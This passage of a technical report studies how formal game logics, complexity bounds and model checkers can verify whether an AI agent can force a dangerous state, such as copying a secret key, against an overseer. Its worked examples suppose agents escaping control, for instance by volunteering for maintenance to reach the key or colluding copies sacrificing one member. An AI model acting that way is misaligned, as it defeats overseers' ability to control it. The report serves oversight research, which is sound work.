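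The threat to suspend volunteers isn't credible, though, because this overseer would rather put a volunteer to work. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) studies subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats because the strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. In such an equilibrium, the overseer must assign a machine at O2, and the agent can force D from there. So D occurs in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, although the overseer could have prevented it.

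The third goal shows a weakness of all-or-nothing preferences. Once the agent is on a machine, it can force D, so the overseer can't achieve both parts of its goal against an agent that plays well. The overseer then fails whether it suspends the agent or lets it take the key, and is indifferent between the two in the model. A real overseer would consider a delayed repair much less serious than a stolen key, so a more realistic model would need to rank the outcomes.

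Equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the others', which is a lot to expect of people dealing with an unfamiliar AI agent. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) replaces equilibrium with the assumption that all players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. An even weaker assumption is that the overseer plays a best-effort strategy for its own goal. An overseer that wants the agent on a machine can achieve this with a single move at O2, so every best-effort strategy makes such a move there. The agent therefore has a plan that reaches D against all such overseers, and neither side has to predict the other's strategy.

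A Nash equilibrium also considers only one player changing its strategy at a time, which is not enough if a second AI agent might collude with the first. Brice analyses strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm another player without also harming one of its own members. But such an equilibrium gives little protection against a coalition that is willing to sacrifice a member, for example by letting the overseer shut down one agent while another copies the key.

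For some kinds of game, we can again find an equilibrium that reaches D by pruning a graph and searching for a path. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) gives an algorithm for games in which each player wants a high average reward over time. The algorithm calculates how severely the others can punish each player for deviating, and removes states and moves where punishment would not deter a deviation. It then searches the remaining graph for a path that satisfies the formula and gives every player enough reward. This method requires the modeller to know what every player wants and how much, whereas modelling a fixed overseer requires knowing what the overseer does.

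Most of this work leaves out chance. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that the field strongly prefers deterministic systems, and begins to extend equilibrium analysis to probabilistic ones. Modeling an overseer that has its own priorities and also makes mistakes requires both equilibrium analysis and probability.

Some games have no equilibrium. Brice describes a player who must eventually make a certain move but always gains by waiting one more round, so it has no best strategy. An overseer who profits from an agent's work and keeps postponing its shutdown could be in this position. The claim "D occurs in no equilibrium" is then true only because there are no equilibria, so it provides no evidence of safety. For games with average rewards, Brice instead considers the responses that are as close to rational as possible, meaning those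 that minimize the largest gain any player could get by deviating.

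## What can strategy logic express that alternating-time temporal logic cannot?

A company that deploys an AI agent wants to keep it out of D and still get some work done. ATL can easily express either demand alone, but it is harder to express in ATL that a single overseer policy meets both.

Suppose an agent asks for access to a company's live systems to install an update. T is the state where it has installed the update.

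| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| P: the request is pending | overseer | W (approve) or S (refuse and shut the agent down) |
| W: the agent has access | agent | T (install the update) or D (copy the key) |
| T, D, S | nobody | the same state forever |

The obvious ATL formula joins the two demands with "and":

⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ¬D ∧ EF T

It is true at P because the overseer can prevent D by refusing, and the run P, W, T installs the update. But that run requires the overseer to approve, which lets the agent choose between T and D, so no single policy rules out D and leaves T possible.

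### Variables for strategies

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, introduced a logic in 2007 that has variables for strategies. It covers turn-based games with two players. If x is a strategy for the agent and y is one for the overseer, (F D)(x, y) means that the run produced by x and y together reaches D. The company's demand is then:

∃y ( ∀x (G ¬D)(x, y) ∧ ∃x (F T)(x, y) )

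The formula is true when the overseer has a strategy y under which every agent strategy avoids D and at least one reaches T. Both halves use the same y, so the overseer can't refuse in one and approve in the other. The formula is false at P.

Now suppose the company adds a separate confirmation for reading the key file. At W, the agent can still install the update, but if it tries to copy the key, the game moves to a new state C. There the overseer either allows the copy, which leads to D, or blocks it and shuts the agent down. The policy "approve at P, block at C" makes the new formula true. The ATL formula was already true before the change, so checking it can't show that the change helped.

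Mogavero and colleagues extended the logic to any number of players, who may also move at the same time. Their version, usually called SL, separates choosing a strategy from assigning it to a player. It adds three constructions to the usual temporal operators:

- ∃x φ is true if φ is true for at least one strategy x.
- ∀x φ is true if φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x) φ is true if φ is true when player a follows strategy x.

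The third construction is a binding, which assigns a strategy to a player. Once every player has a strategy, only one run is possible, and F and G describe what happens along it. If a formula inside F or G is evaluated after ten steps, each player continues its strategy from that point, taking those steps into account. A player changes strategy only if the formula contains a new binding for it.

The report's earlier claims all translate into SL:

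| Claim | In strategy logic |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D | ∃x ∀y (agent, x)(overseer, y) F D |
| ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ¬D | ∃y ∀x (agent, x)(overseer, y) G ¬D |
| EF D | ∃x ∃y (agent, x)(overseer, y) F D |
| AF D | ∀x ∀y (agent, x)(overseer, y) F D |

Separate bindings also allow two players to share a strategy, which the 2007 version didn't. This is useful for modelling two copies of the same AI model:

∃x ∀y (agent 1, x)(agent 2, x)(overseer, y) F D

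Suppose a safe holds the key and opens only if one agent presses the left button while the other presses the right. The agents can force it open if they use different strategies but not if they share one, because in strategy logic both see the same history and so would press the same button. In practice, copies of an agent may have different instructions or see different things, and the modeller should then give them separate strategy variables.

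### Why nesting ATL operators doesn't help

One might try to tie the two demands together in ATL by putting one inside the other:

⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G (¬D ∧ EF T)

This formula requires the overseer to avoid D while T always remains reachable. In the original approval game, it is false at P, as it should be. But if the overseer may also leave the request pending, which adds an arrow from P back to P, the formula becomes true, because the overseer can leave the request pending forever. D never happens, and EF T is true at every step because the overseer could still approve. But an overseer following this policy never approves, so the agent never installs the update.

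The problem is that every ATL operator chooses strategies afresh. EF T considers all runs from the current state, including those where the overseer abandons the policy that the outer operator chose for it. In SL, the inner part can give the agent a new strategy and leave the overseer's in place:

∃y ∀x (agent, x)(overseer, y) G (¬D ∧ ∃z (agent, z) F T)

This is false at P, because if the overseer ever approves, the agent can copy the key, and if the overseer never approves, T is unreachable.

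There is, however, a less obvious ATL formula that does tie the two demands together in a turn-based game where both players see everything. Call a state safe if ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ¬D is true there. With U for "until", the formula is:

E (safe U (T ∧ safe))

The overseer has a policy that prevents D and keeps T reachable exactly when some run reaches T through only safe states, including T itself. The overseer can follow this run for as long as the agent does. If the agent leaves the run, the next state is still safe, because the safe states form a trap for the agent, meaning that the agent cannot force play out of them. The overseer can then switch to a strategy that prevents D. Conversely, a policy that prevents D and keeps T reachable visits only safe states, and at least one of its runs reaches T.

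In the original approval game, the only route to T passes through W, which isn't safe. Once the company adds the confirmation step, W is safe and the formula becomes true. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a more general result for ATL\*, which extends ATL to more complex temporal goals. ATL\* can express that each player has a strategy that guarantees its own goal and that the two strategies together achieve a third. Here, the overseer's strategy guarantees that D never happens, the agent's strategy need not guarantee anything, and together they reach T.

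ATL\* does fail when one policy has to leave two separate possibilities open. Chatterjee and colleagues give a formula of this kind that has no equivalent in ATL\*. With the overseer as the player whose strategy stays fixed, it is:

∃y ( ∃x (G p)(x, y) ∧ ∃x (G q)(x, y) )

Suppose p means that the company's website is running and q means that its mail service is running. Both are running now, but the overseer has to switch one off permanently. The agent can keep the other running or let it crash. Either service could run forever if the overseer left it on, so EG p and EG q are both true. But no single overseer strategy makes it possible for the website to run forever and also possible for the mail service to, so the strategy-logic formula is false.

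Strategy variables also make it possible to describe particular kinds of opponent. Let M mean that every offer of maintenance is followed immediately by an assignment to a machine. Then the following formula means that the agent has a plan that reaches D against every overseer whose policy guarantees M:

∃x ∀y ( ∀x′ M(x′, y) → (F D)(x, y) )

It is true in version 2 of the key example because an agent that volunteers is then sure to get a machine, from which it can force D. But ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is false there.

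This logic can also express the strict dominance that defines best-effort strategies. Strategy x′ strictly dominates x if:

∀y ( (F D)(x, y) → (F D)(x′, y) ) ∧ ∃y ( (F D)(x′, y) ∧ ¬(F D)(x, y) )

ATL can't express such a property of a particular strategy because it has no names for strategies. Mogavero and colleagues also use SL to express that a game has a Nash equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

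### Keeping earlier strategies in force

ATL with strategy contexts solves the problem of fresh choices without adding variables. In this logic, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2010, players keep the strategies that outer operators gave them unless the formula changes or removes them. The strategies currently in force are called the context. Writing the operator with dots to distinguish it from ATL's, the company's demand is:

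⟨·overseer·⟩ ( ⟨·no player·⟩G ¬D ∧ ⟨·agent·⟩F T )

The outer operator chooses a strategy for the overseer. The subformula ⟨·no player·⟩G ¬D requires every run that this strategy permits to avoid D. The subformula ⟨·agent·⟩F T requires the agent to have a strategy that reaches T while the overseer keeps following the chosen strategy.

An operator in this logic expresses what a coalition can achieve given the strategies that other players are already following. In the original approval game, ⟨·agent·⟩F T and ⟨·agent·⟩F D are both true if the overseer approves and both false if it refuses. The company wants a policy under which only the claim about T is true, and neither option provides one.

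Mogavero and colleagues note that this logic can express much more than ATL\* but less than full SL. For example, it can't express the requirement that two players share a strategy, so we can't use it to state the claim about two copies of a model opening the safe.

### An environment that withholds choices

Module checking keeps the formulas of CTL but changes which runs they refer to. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking* illustrates this with two drinks machines. Both boil water and then serve tea or coffee, but one makes the choice itself and the other asks the customer. Both have the same tree of possible runs, and an ordinary model checker finds that tea is always possible in both. But the machine that asks the customer will never serve tea if none of its customers like it.

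To check a formula, we unfold the graph into a tree of all possible runs. Wherever the environment moves, it may cut some of the branches but must leave at least one, and it may make different cuts each time a run returns to the same state. Wherever the system moves, all branches remain. A module satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every tree the environment can produce this way.

In the key example, we can treat the agent as the system and the overseer as the environment. Module checking tests whether EF D remains true whatever the overseer withholds. It does in version 1 but not in version 2, where the overseer can withhold the grant and both machines.

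These answers match those for ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D. In a turn-based game where both players see everything, EF D passes module checking exactly when the agent can force D. The hardest case for the agent is an overseer that leaves only one option open at each of its turns, which amounts to an ordinary overseer strategy. If the agent can reach D against every such strategy, it can force D, because the game is determined. Godefroid, in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking*, likewise uses module checking to determine whether a malicious intruder has a winning strategy.

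Letting the environment withhold choices doesn't affect whether AG ¬D, the claim that every run avoids D, holds. The environment may choose to withhold nothing, so the full tree must satisfy the claim. If it does, removing branches can't create a run that reaches D.

An environment in module checking can leave several moves open instead of picking one, as a company rule does when it permits an overseer to do either of two things. In the example with the website and the mail service, no overseer strategy leaves both services with a chance of staying up, but the rule "switch off whichever you like" does. The tree for this rule contains a run where the website stays up forever and another where the mail service does.

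Even this extra freedom doesn't help in the approval game. A rule for state P can permit approval, refusal or both. If it permits approval, the tree contains a run to D, and if it doesn't, no run reaches T. The company would need to add the confirmation step or something similar.

*On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) proves that even ATL\* does not cover module checking, although researchers had commonly assumed that ATL did. In module checking, an environment strategy can leave several moves open and stays in force throughout the formula, and ATL lacks both features. The paper illustrates module checking with a cash machine where customers may deposit money, withdraw it or check their balance. EF "deposit" is true in the ordinary sense but false under module checking, because there might be an endless queue of customers who never want to deposit anything.

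*On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) studies a combination of the two approaches, in which the environment first withholds choices and an ATL\* formula then describes the remaining game. An evaluator could use it to ask whether two AI agents can together force D under every set of company rules, even if a third agent tries to stop them.

### Blocking moves within a budget

Defenders of a computer network can close some of the connections an intruder might use, though they often can't dictate what happens next. Catta, Leneutre and Malvone (2023), in *Reasoning About Dynamic Game Models Using Obstruction Logic*, model this as a game on a graph between a Traveler and a Demon. Despite its name, the Demon is the defender, and the Traveler is the intruder. Each arrow in the graph has a cost. In every round, the Demon disables some of the arrows leaving the Traveler's current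 state, at a total cost of at most n, but must leave at least one. The Traveler then follows one of the remaining arrows, and the disabled ones become available again.

The formula ⟨†n⟩G ¬D means that the Demon has a strategy within the budget n that keeps the Traveler out of D. Suppose an AI agent moves around the following network, where each number is the amount of the budget needed to block that connection for one round.

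| The agent is on | It can move to |
|---|---|
| the workspace | the backup machine (1) or the deployment machine (2) |
| the backup machine | the workspace (1) or the deployment machine (1) |
| the deployment machine | the workspace (1) or D (3) |

With a budget of 2, the defender can keep an agent that starts in the workspace out of D by blocking the connection to the deployment machine whenever the agent is on either of the other two machines. With a budget of 1, the defender can't block the agent's direct move from the workspace to the deployment machine, or its last step to D. If the agent starts on the deployment machine, the defender needs a budget of 3.

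The earlier search, which finds the overseer's trap by deleting states, also gives these answers if we change its test for keeping a state. A state now stays in the set if at least one of its arrows leads into the set and its arrows that leave the set cost at most n in total. With a budget of 2, the search deletes the deployment machine and stops. With a budget of 1, it goes on to delete the workspace and then the backup machine.

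Obstruction logic can therefore express how large a budget the defender needs in each round to enforce a property. With a budget of zero, the agent makes every choice, so ⟨†0⟩G ¬D is true exactly when EF D is false. A larger budget never makes the defender worse off, but it doesn't always help. If every arrow from a state leads to D, no budget is enough, because the defender must leave at least one arrow in place. The budget n is renewed every round, so it limits only what the defender can do in a single round, and total spending over a year may still be large.

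Catta and colleagues apply the logic to an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take and the access each step gives. The defender uses moving target defence, which reconfigures a system so that a particular attack step fails for the time being. In their example, the intruder can gain full control of a server in three of the six states, but in one of those states the defender also learns who the intruder is. They check two goals:

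- Whenever the intruder controls the server, the defender can still make sure of identifying it eventually. A budget of 3 per round is enough.
- The intruder doesn't control the server at any time before the defender has identified it. A budget of 5 per round is enough.

Three later papers extend this idea. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) adds probabilities, *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) adds real time, and *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* has several ordinary players in addition to the Demon.

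*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) studies a defender, the Demon, that permanently removes arrows anywhere in the graph, so it can prepare before an agent arrives. Suppose the agent is two moves away from a machine with four connections. Three lead to servers with copies of the key, and one leads to a harmless server where the agent must stay. With temporary blocks, the defender needs a budget of three connections per turn, because it must block all the dangerous ones at once when the agent reaches the machine. With permanent removal, a budget of one is enough, because the defender can remove one dangerous connection before each of the agent's two moves to the machine and the last one before the agent leaves it.

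An opponent may also open new connections. Catta and colleagues call a player who adds connections an angel, even if it is working for the attacker. In one of their examples, a user is stuck in an error state after a failed login, and a security engineer wants to keep that user out of the administration module. With a budget of 2, the engineer can guarantee this if an accomplice can spend only 1 per round on new connections, but not if the accomplice can spend 2. An evaluator who models an AI agent's network as fixed would miss this danger if the agent, or someone helping it, can change access rules.

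An ordinary game can also represent a changing network if each state records which connections still exist. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) does this for games where one player tries to reach a goal while the other deletes arrows from the graph. ATL then applies as usual, but the number of states can become enormous. A network with 20 removable connections has more than a million versions, and the agent may be on any machine in each of them.

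## What does each check cost?

The computation a check needs depends on the size of the model and on the question being asked. The model grows quickly as an evaluator adds detail. A question that involves an opponent, hidden information or a complicated goal can make even a tiny model hard to check.

### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input length n grows. Polynomial growth stays below a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes unmanageable. Each class in this table contains all the classes above it.

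| Class | What is enough to solve every problem in the class |
|---|---|
| NL | memory proportional to the logarithm of n, with lucky guesses |
| P | polynomial time |
| NP | polynomial time, with lucky guesses |
| Δ₂ᴾ | polynomial time, with instant answers to NP questions |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, with no limit on time |
| EXPTIME | exponential time |
| 2EXPTIME | doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ |

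"With lucky guesses" means the answer is yes if at least one series of guesses leads to a yes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Non-elementary and undecidable problems are harder than all of these. A problem is non-elementary if no fixed number of stacked exponents limits the time needed to solve it, and undecidable if no algorithm gets every case right.

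The input can be an explicit graph, which lists every state and every arrow, or a compact description, which lists variables and the rules by which they change, as a computer program does.

| Check | Input | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| EF D | explicit graph | linear time, NL-complete |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D | explicit graph | linear time, P-complete |
| EF D | compact description | PSPACE-complete |
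| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D, players take turns | compact description | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL\* | explicit graph | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic with one goal at a time | explicit graph | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full strategy logic | explicit graph | non-elementary |
| Module checking with ATL | explicit graph | EXPTIME-complete |
| Module checking with ATL\* | explicit graph | 3EXPTIME-complete (one exponent more than 2EXPTIME) |
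| ATL, partial information, no recall | explicit graph | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL, partial information, perfect recall | explicit graph | EXPTIME-complete for single agents, undecidable for coalitions |
| Highest probability of D in a Markov decision process | explicit graph | polynomial time |
| The same against an opponent (stochastic game) | explicit graph | between P and NP |

Alur and colleagues give the results for ATL and ATL\* with full information, and Mogavero and colleagues give those for strategy logic. The module-checking results come from *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking*, and Jamroga and colleagues list the complexity results for partial information. The rows on compact descriptions and on probabilities contain standard results in complexity theory.

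### Why an opponent makes the check harder

A computer can confirm EF D by guessing a run one state at a time. It needs to store only the current state, which takes 20 bits if there are a million states. To confirm that the agent can force D, the computer must check every reply the overseer could make, so it has to keep going back to branches it hasn't examined.

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer made this difference precise in 1981 with the alternating Turing machine, a version of the standard mathematical model of a computer that has two kinds of choice. An existential choice succeeds if at least one continuation succeeds, and a universal choice succeeds only if every continuation does. The computation is therefore a game between one player who makes the existential choices and another who makes the universal choices, and the answer is yes if the existential player can force a yes.

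With memory proportional to log n, alternating machines solve exactly the problems in P, and with polynomial memory they solve exactly those in EXPTIME. Without universal choices, the same amounts of memory give only NL and PSPACE. These are the classes in the first four rows of the table of checks.

Even with so little memory, the game can check the result of a much longer computation. Suppose the existential player claims that a long computation ends with "yes" in a certain memory cell. What a cell contains, including whether the machine is working on it then, depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. So the existential player states what those three cells contained, and the universal player picks one of the three statements to challenge. The existential player defends that statement in the same way, and they repeat this one step earlier each time until they reach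 the input, which both can read.

If the original claim is false, at least one of the three statements in each round is false, and the universal player can keep challenging a false one until it contradicts the input. The existential player can therefore win exactly when the claim is true. The game needs to record only one cell, one step number and one claimed content at a time, so a short description of a game can encode an exponentially long computation.

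EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide forcing from compact descriptions in every case. Nobody has proved the same for EF D, because it is still unknown whether PSPACE is larger than P.

A computer can also check existential reachability from a compact description in a way that saves memory. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a path may have up to about a million steps. The computer can try every possible midpoint and check the two halves separately, splitting each half again in the same way. The splitting goes 20 levels deep, and each level stores about three 20-bit states, for a total of roughly 1,200 bits. Marking every state on a list would take more than a million bits. Splitting paths takes far more time than using the list, and it doesn't work for forcing, because different replies by the overseer can lead through different midpoints.

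### Why linear time can still be too slow

The attractor search takes time linear in the number of arrows in the graph. Evaluators usually describe a system with variables, such as whether the agent has an account on a server or whether logging is on. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

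If a program handles a million states per second, checking every combination of 20 true-or-false variables takes about one second. Forty variables take almost 13 days, and 60 take more than 36,000 years. Some combinations may be unreachable from the starting state, which reduces the work, but the number of reachable states often grows exponentially too.

Simultaneous moves also make the model larger. Alur and colleagues count a separate transition for every combination of moves, so ten players with five moves each produce 9,765,625 transitions from a single state.

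Most tools avoid listing states by storing sets of them as binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a graph and store repeated parts only once. The set of states in which logging is on needs a single decision node, even if it contains half a million states, but other sets have no small diagram. Alur and colleagues point out that even one backward step can be hard in this form. Finding a state from which some next state lies in the set is an NP problem. Finding one from which a coalition can force the next state into the set may take polynomial memory or worse, even with only two players.

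With full information, though, an evaluator who has already built an explicit graph to check EF D can also check forcing against an opponent with almost no extra computation. The size of the model accounts for nearly all the computation.

### Costs that come from the question

More complicated goals can take much longer to check. To check an ATL\* formula, a tool first translates its temporal part into an automaton, a machine that reads a run and tracks which parts of the goal are still unresolved. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For formulas of bounded size, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the graph. The same holds for module checking.

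In strategy logic, the time and memory needed to check a formula depend on how often "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" alternate. Mogavero and colleagues show that a formula with k alternations can require memory that grows as a tower of k exponents. For any fixed formula, however, the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

The fragment of strategy logic with one goal at a time avoids the tower of exponentials because a player's best move after a given history depends only on what the other strategies do along that history. In full strategy logic, the best move may also depend on what the other strategies would do in situations that never arise.

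The company wants one overseer policy that prevents D and leaves the useful task T possible. This requirement combines two goals, so it falls outside the fragment that can be checked quickly. But in turn-based games with full information, checking the equivalent ATL formula takes only two linear-time searches, one for the safe states and one for a path through them to T. Looking for a simpler formula before running a slow check can therefore save time.

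Fairness assumptions can also make checking harder. ATL model checking becomes PSPACE-complete when a model requires that certain moves happen infinitely often if they are available infinitely often. The running time of Alur and colleagues' algorithm can then grow exponentially with the number of such requirements. The state-by-state fairness behind strong cyclic plans is a special case that can still be checked in polynomial time.

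Hidden information requires more computation for a different reason. Because the agent's strategy must be uniform, an algorithm can't choose the move at each state separately and may have to compare whole strategies. With 30 distinguishable situations and three moves in each, there are more than 200 trillion memoryless strategies. We can easily check any one of them by deleting the arrows it doesn't use and searching what is left, but finding one that works is hard, as is typical of NP problems. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, note that most methods have to try all strategies in the worst case, and that there are usually far more strategies than states.

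For coalitions with perfect recall, the problem becomes undecidable. An opponent can question two members of the coalition separately about successive steps of a long computation and compare their answers. One can design the game so that the coalition is sure to win only if both members describe the same valid computation. An algorithm that solved every such game could determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

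If the overseer's moves have known probabilities, linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, can find the agent's best chance of reaching D in polynomial time. A stochastic game has an opponent as well as chance. If the game is turn-based, guessing a memoryless strategy for one side leaves a Markov decision process, which can also be solved in polynomial time. A good guess for the agent can therefore prove that its chance is at least, say, one half, and a good guess for the overseer can prove that it is lower. Whether an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time without guessing has been an open question for decades. PRISM-games, a tool that Chen and colleagues presented in 2013, checks models of this kind with several players.

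### What the tools manage

In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present the first model checker built for all of ATL\*. They tested it on a game in which players raise a counter and a coalition tries to force it to its maximum. Checking a model with nearly 500,000 states took more than 27 hours using an explicit list of states. Checking a model with more than three million states took less than an hour and a half using decision diagrams.

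They then kept the model at about 1,000 states and made the formula longer by requiring the counter to pass through more and more values in order. The running time grew steadily up to 11 values and exponentially after that. From 19 values on, none of the three programs that translate formulas into automata could finish. The model stayed small, so the slowdown came from the formula.

These two experiments used finite runs, which end after a limited number of steps. Checks on infinite runs often took several orders of magnitude longer because they need a more complicated kind of automaton. An evaluation that gives an AI agent a fixed number of steps can use the faster check for finite runs.

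MCMAS is an older, widely used model checker for systems with several agents. One extension checks strategy logic with one goal at a time, which can also express ATL\*. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared the two tools on processes competing for a shared resource, where each process must be able to ensure that it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS extension |
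|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
| 6 | 257 | 21 seconds | 16.9 hours |

Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, but the newer tool was about 2,800 times as fast on the largest example. Complexity classes describe the worst case as inputs grow, so two tools for problems in the same class can run at very different speeds on the same model.

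The example closest to an AI agent on a company's network has one attacker, five servers and two automated defenders with a shared budget. The tool checked versions with more than a million states in under an hour. It also calculated the smallest budget that let the defenders guarantee that a given server was not compromised at the end of ten steps. That budget was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to judge how suspicious a server looked.

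These budgets may be too low for real defenders, who can't see everything the attacker does. The model approximates this limited view by restricting which actions the defenders may take at each level of suspicion. But when several actions are allowed, the choice between them can still depend on facts that a real defender wouldn't know.

Exact checks under partial information are much slower. MCMAS does them by going through the uniform strategies one by one. Jamroga and colleagues ran it on the last few tricks of a bridge game, where the player can't see the opponents' cards. A model with 310 states took 2.4 hours. In a variant where the player doesn't notice the opponents' cards until the end of each trick, a model with only 19 states took almost 15 hours. ATL\*AS needed about a tenth of that time for three million states with full information. The computers and formulas differed, but those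 differences are far too small to explain the gap.

### Settling a case with two bounds

An evaluator often needs only a yes or no for one particular model. Two cheap checks can sometimes provide this even when an exact check is out of reach. One check must never overestimate the agent and the other must never underestimate it:

lower bound says yes ⇒ the agent can force D ⇒ upper bound says yes

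The agent can force D if the lower-bound check returns yes, and it can't if the upper-bound check returns no. The question remains open only if the lower-bound check returns no and the upper-bound check returns yes.

The upper bound is the ordinary attractor search, which gives the agent full information. The search has to succeed from every state that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. The lower bound is harder to construct, because a naive backward search can overestimate or underestimate what the agent can force. Jamroga and colleagues found a correct version, which treats each group of indistinguishable states as a unit. For a single agent, the search starts from the states where the agent knows that D is true. It then adds a group only if one uniform strategy leads from every state in the group into the set collected so far. The agent may take several steps inside the group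 before leaving it, and the number of steps may differ from state to state.

For a single agent, computing either bound takes time linear in the size of the model. The test cases were elections in which a coercer tries to control the votes, and the card game bridge. In this table, only the times for the exact check include building the model.

| Model | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact check | Bounds agree |
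|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 2 voters | 225 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 15 s | 100% |
| Election, 4 voters | 50,625 | 23 s | 0.8 s | no answer in 48 hours | 100% |
| Bridge, 4 cards each | 534,722 | 172 s | 2.6 s | no answer in 48 hours | 100% |
| Bridge, 5 cards each (one deal) | 2,443,467 | 76 hours | 32 minutes | no answer in 48 hours | 100% |
| Bridge, inattentive player, 3 cards each | 51,865 | 29 s | 2.5 s | no answer in 48 hours | 80% |

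The election rows are for a goal that the coercer can achieve. For a goal that a voter couldn't achieve, the exact check took only 0.12 seconds with four voters. MCMAS took much longer to find a winning strategy than to report that there was none.

The bounds are less useful for larger games. In the reported tests, they disagree more often with decks of more than 20 cards. They also don't help if a plan works only because the agent remembers that it is following the plan, as with the man in the pub, who forgets why going home will work. Two common test games, Castles and TianJi, have the same problem because their states don't record what the players have already done. An AI agent that keeps a log of its actions is a better candidate for this method.

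Other methods can find strategies but don't settle every case. The research tool STV includes both these bounds and a search that discards a partial strategy if another one leaves fewer possible outcomes. Jamroga and Kurpiewski start with a strategy that wins with full information and repeatedly remove conflicts, which are places where it prescribes different moves in states the agent can't tell apart. If no conflicts remain, the agent has a real forcing strategy. One may still exist even if the method leaves some conflicts. When the agent had only a few indistinguishable states at a time, this method found forcing strategies where the other two consistently failed.

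A limit on the number of steps can also leave the question open. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, describe bounded model checking, which examines only the first n steps of each run. If the agent can force D within n steps, the answer is "yes". If it can't, the result is inconclusive, because the agent might still be able to force D later. They recommend a third answer for such cases instead of "no". In a turn-based game with full information, the answer is a definite "no" if the agent still can't force D when n reaches the number of states.

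### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Searching for natural strategies, the short lists of rules introduced earlier, is also expensive. Aruta and colleagues give a bound on the number of memoryless candidates with complexity at most k. Apart from constant factors, it is:

(number of symbols)^(k²) × (number of actions)^k

With ten symbols and three actions, this formula gives 90,000 candidate strategies for k = 2 and 27 billion for k = 3. Existing tools check them one by one. When Aruta and colleagues had a language model propose the strategies, the model checker had to examine only one or two candidates per game.

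The system's 92 percent accuracy excludes 51 cases in which the language model's output hit a length limit and broke off. Counting them as failures would lower accuracy to about 89 percent.

The older tool NatSTV needed 0.8 seconds for a game with 6 states and about five minutes for one with 12, and it ran out of time at 14. The new system took about 70 seconds for 6 states but only about 200 seconds for 50 states, with 11 players in the coalition and k = 100. The two tools didn't run on the same games with the same bounds, so the times aren't directly comparable. A large k also gives a tool that tries every candidate far more work, but it makes the language model's task easier because longer strategies are also acceptable.

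The method can prove that the agent can force D, because the checker verifies the winning strategy. If the language model finds no strategy, the agent may still be able to force D. The ordinary ATL check can rule that out only if it finds no winning strategy of any complexity. Otherwise the question remains open, and an evaluator who needs a firm "no" would still have to search through all the candidates.

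The language model also has to read the whole game as a list of states and moves. Its guesses can shorten the search for a strategy, but they don't reduce the number of states. A network described by 20 yes-or-no variables could have about 20,000 times as many states as the largest game in this comparison.

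## What do current tests and verification of AI agents establish?

An evaluator who can't build or check a complete model of a network can instead put an AI agent into a copy of the network and see whether it reaches D. Governments and companies now run such tests, often to measure how well agents carry out cyberattacks. It is easy to conclude too much from the results, whether or not the agent reaches D.

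### What one run proves

The possible outcomes can be set out in a table with a row for every strategy the agent might follow and a column for every policy the overseer might follow. Each cell records whether that pair leads to the dangerous state, D. D is existentially reachable if at least one pair in the table leads to it. The agent can force D if there is a row in which every pair leads to it. The overseer can prevent D if there is a column in which no pair leads to it. A test run fills in a single cell. If chance affects the outcome, each cell contains the probability of reaching D, and a test run provides only one sample from the cell it tests.

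| Claim about the tested setting | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| D is existentially reachable | proved | open |
| The agent can force D | open | open |
| The overseer can prevent D | open | open |
| The overseer policy used in the test prevents D | refuted | open |
| The strategy the agent used in the test forces D | open | refuted |

In the example with the key, testing each design once can make the safer one look more dangerous. Suppose an agent in version 1 asks openly for the key, and the overseer refuses and shuts it down. The evaluator records that the agent failed to reach D, although it could have forced D by volunteering for maintenance. If an agent in version 2 asks openly and a careless overseer grants the request, the evaluator records a success, although the overseer could have prevented it.

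Also, a success in a test is evidence about the real setting only if the same run is possible there. A copy of a network may include an extra route or omit a guard.

### What more runs add

Repeating a test gives a better estimate of one cell. If an agent succeeds in all n runs, the 95 percent lower bound on its chance of success is the value p for which n successes in a row would have a probability of 5 percent:

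p = 0.05^(1/n)

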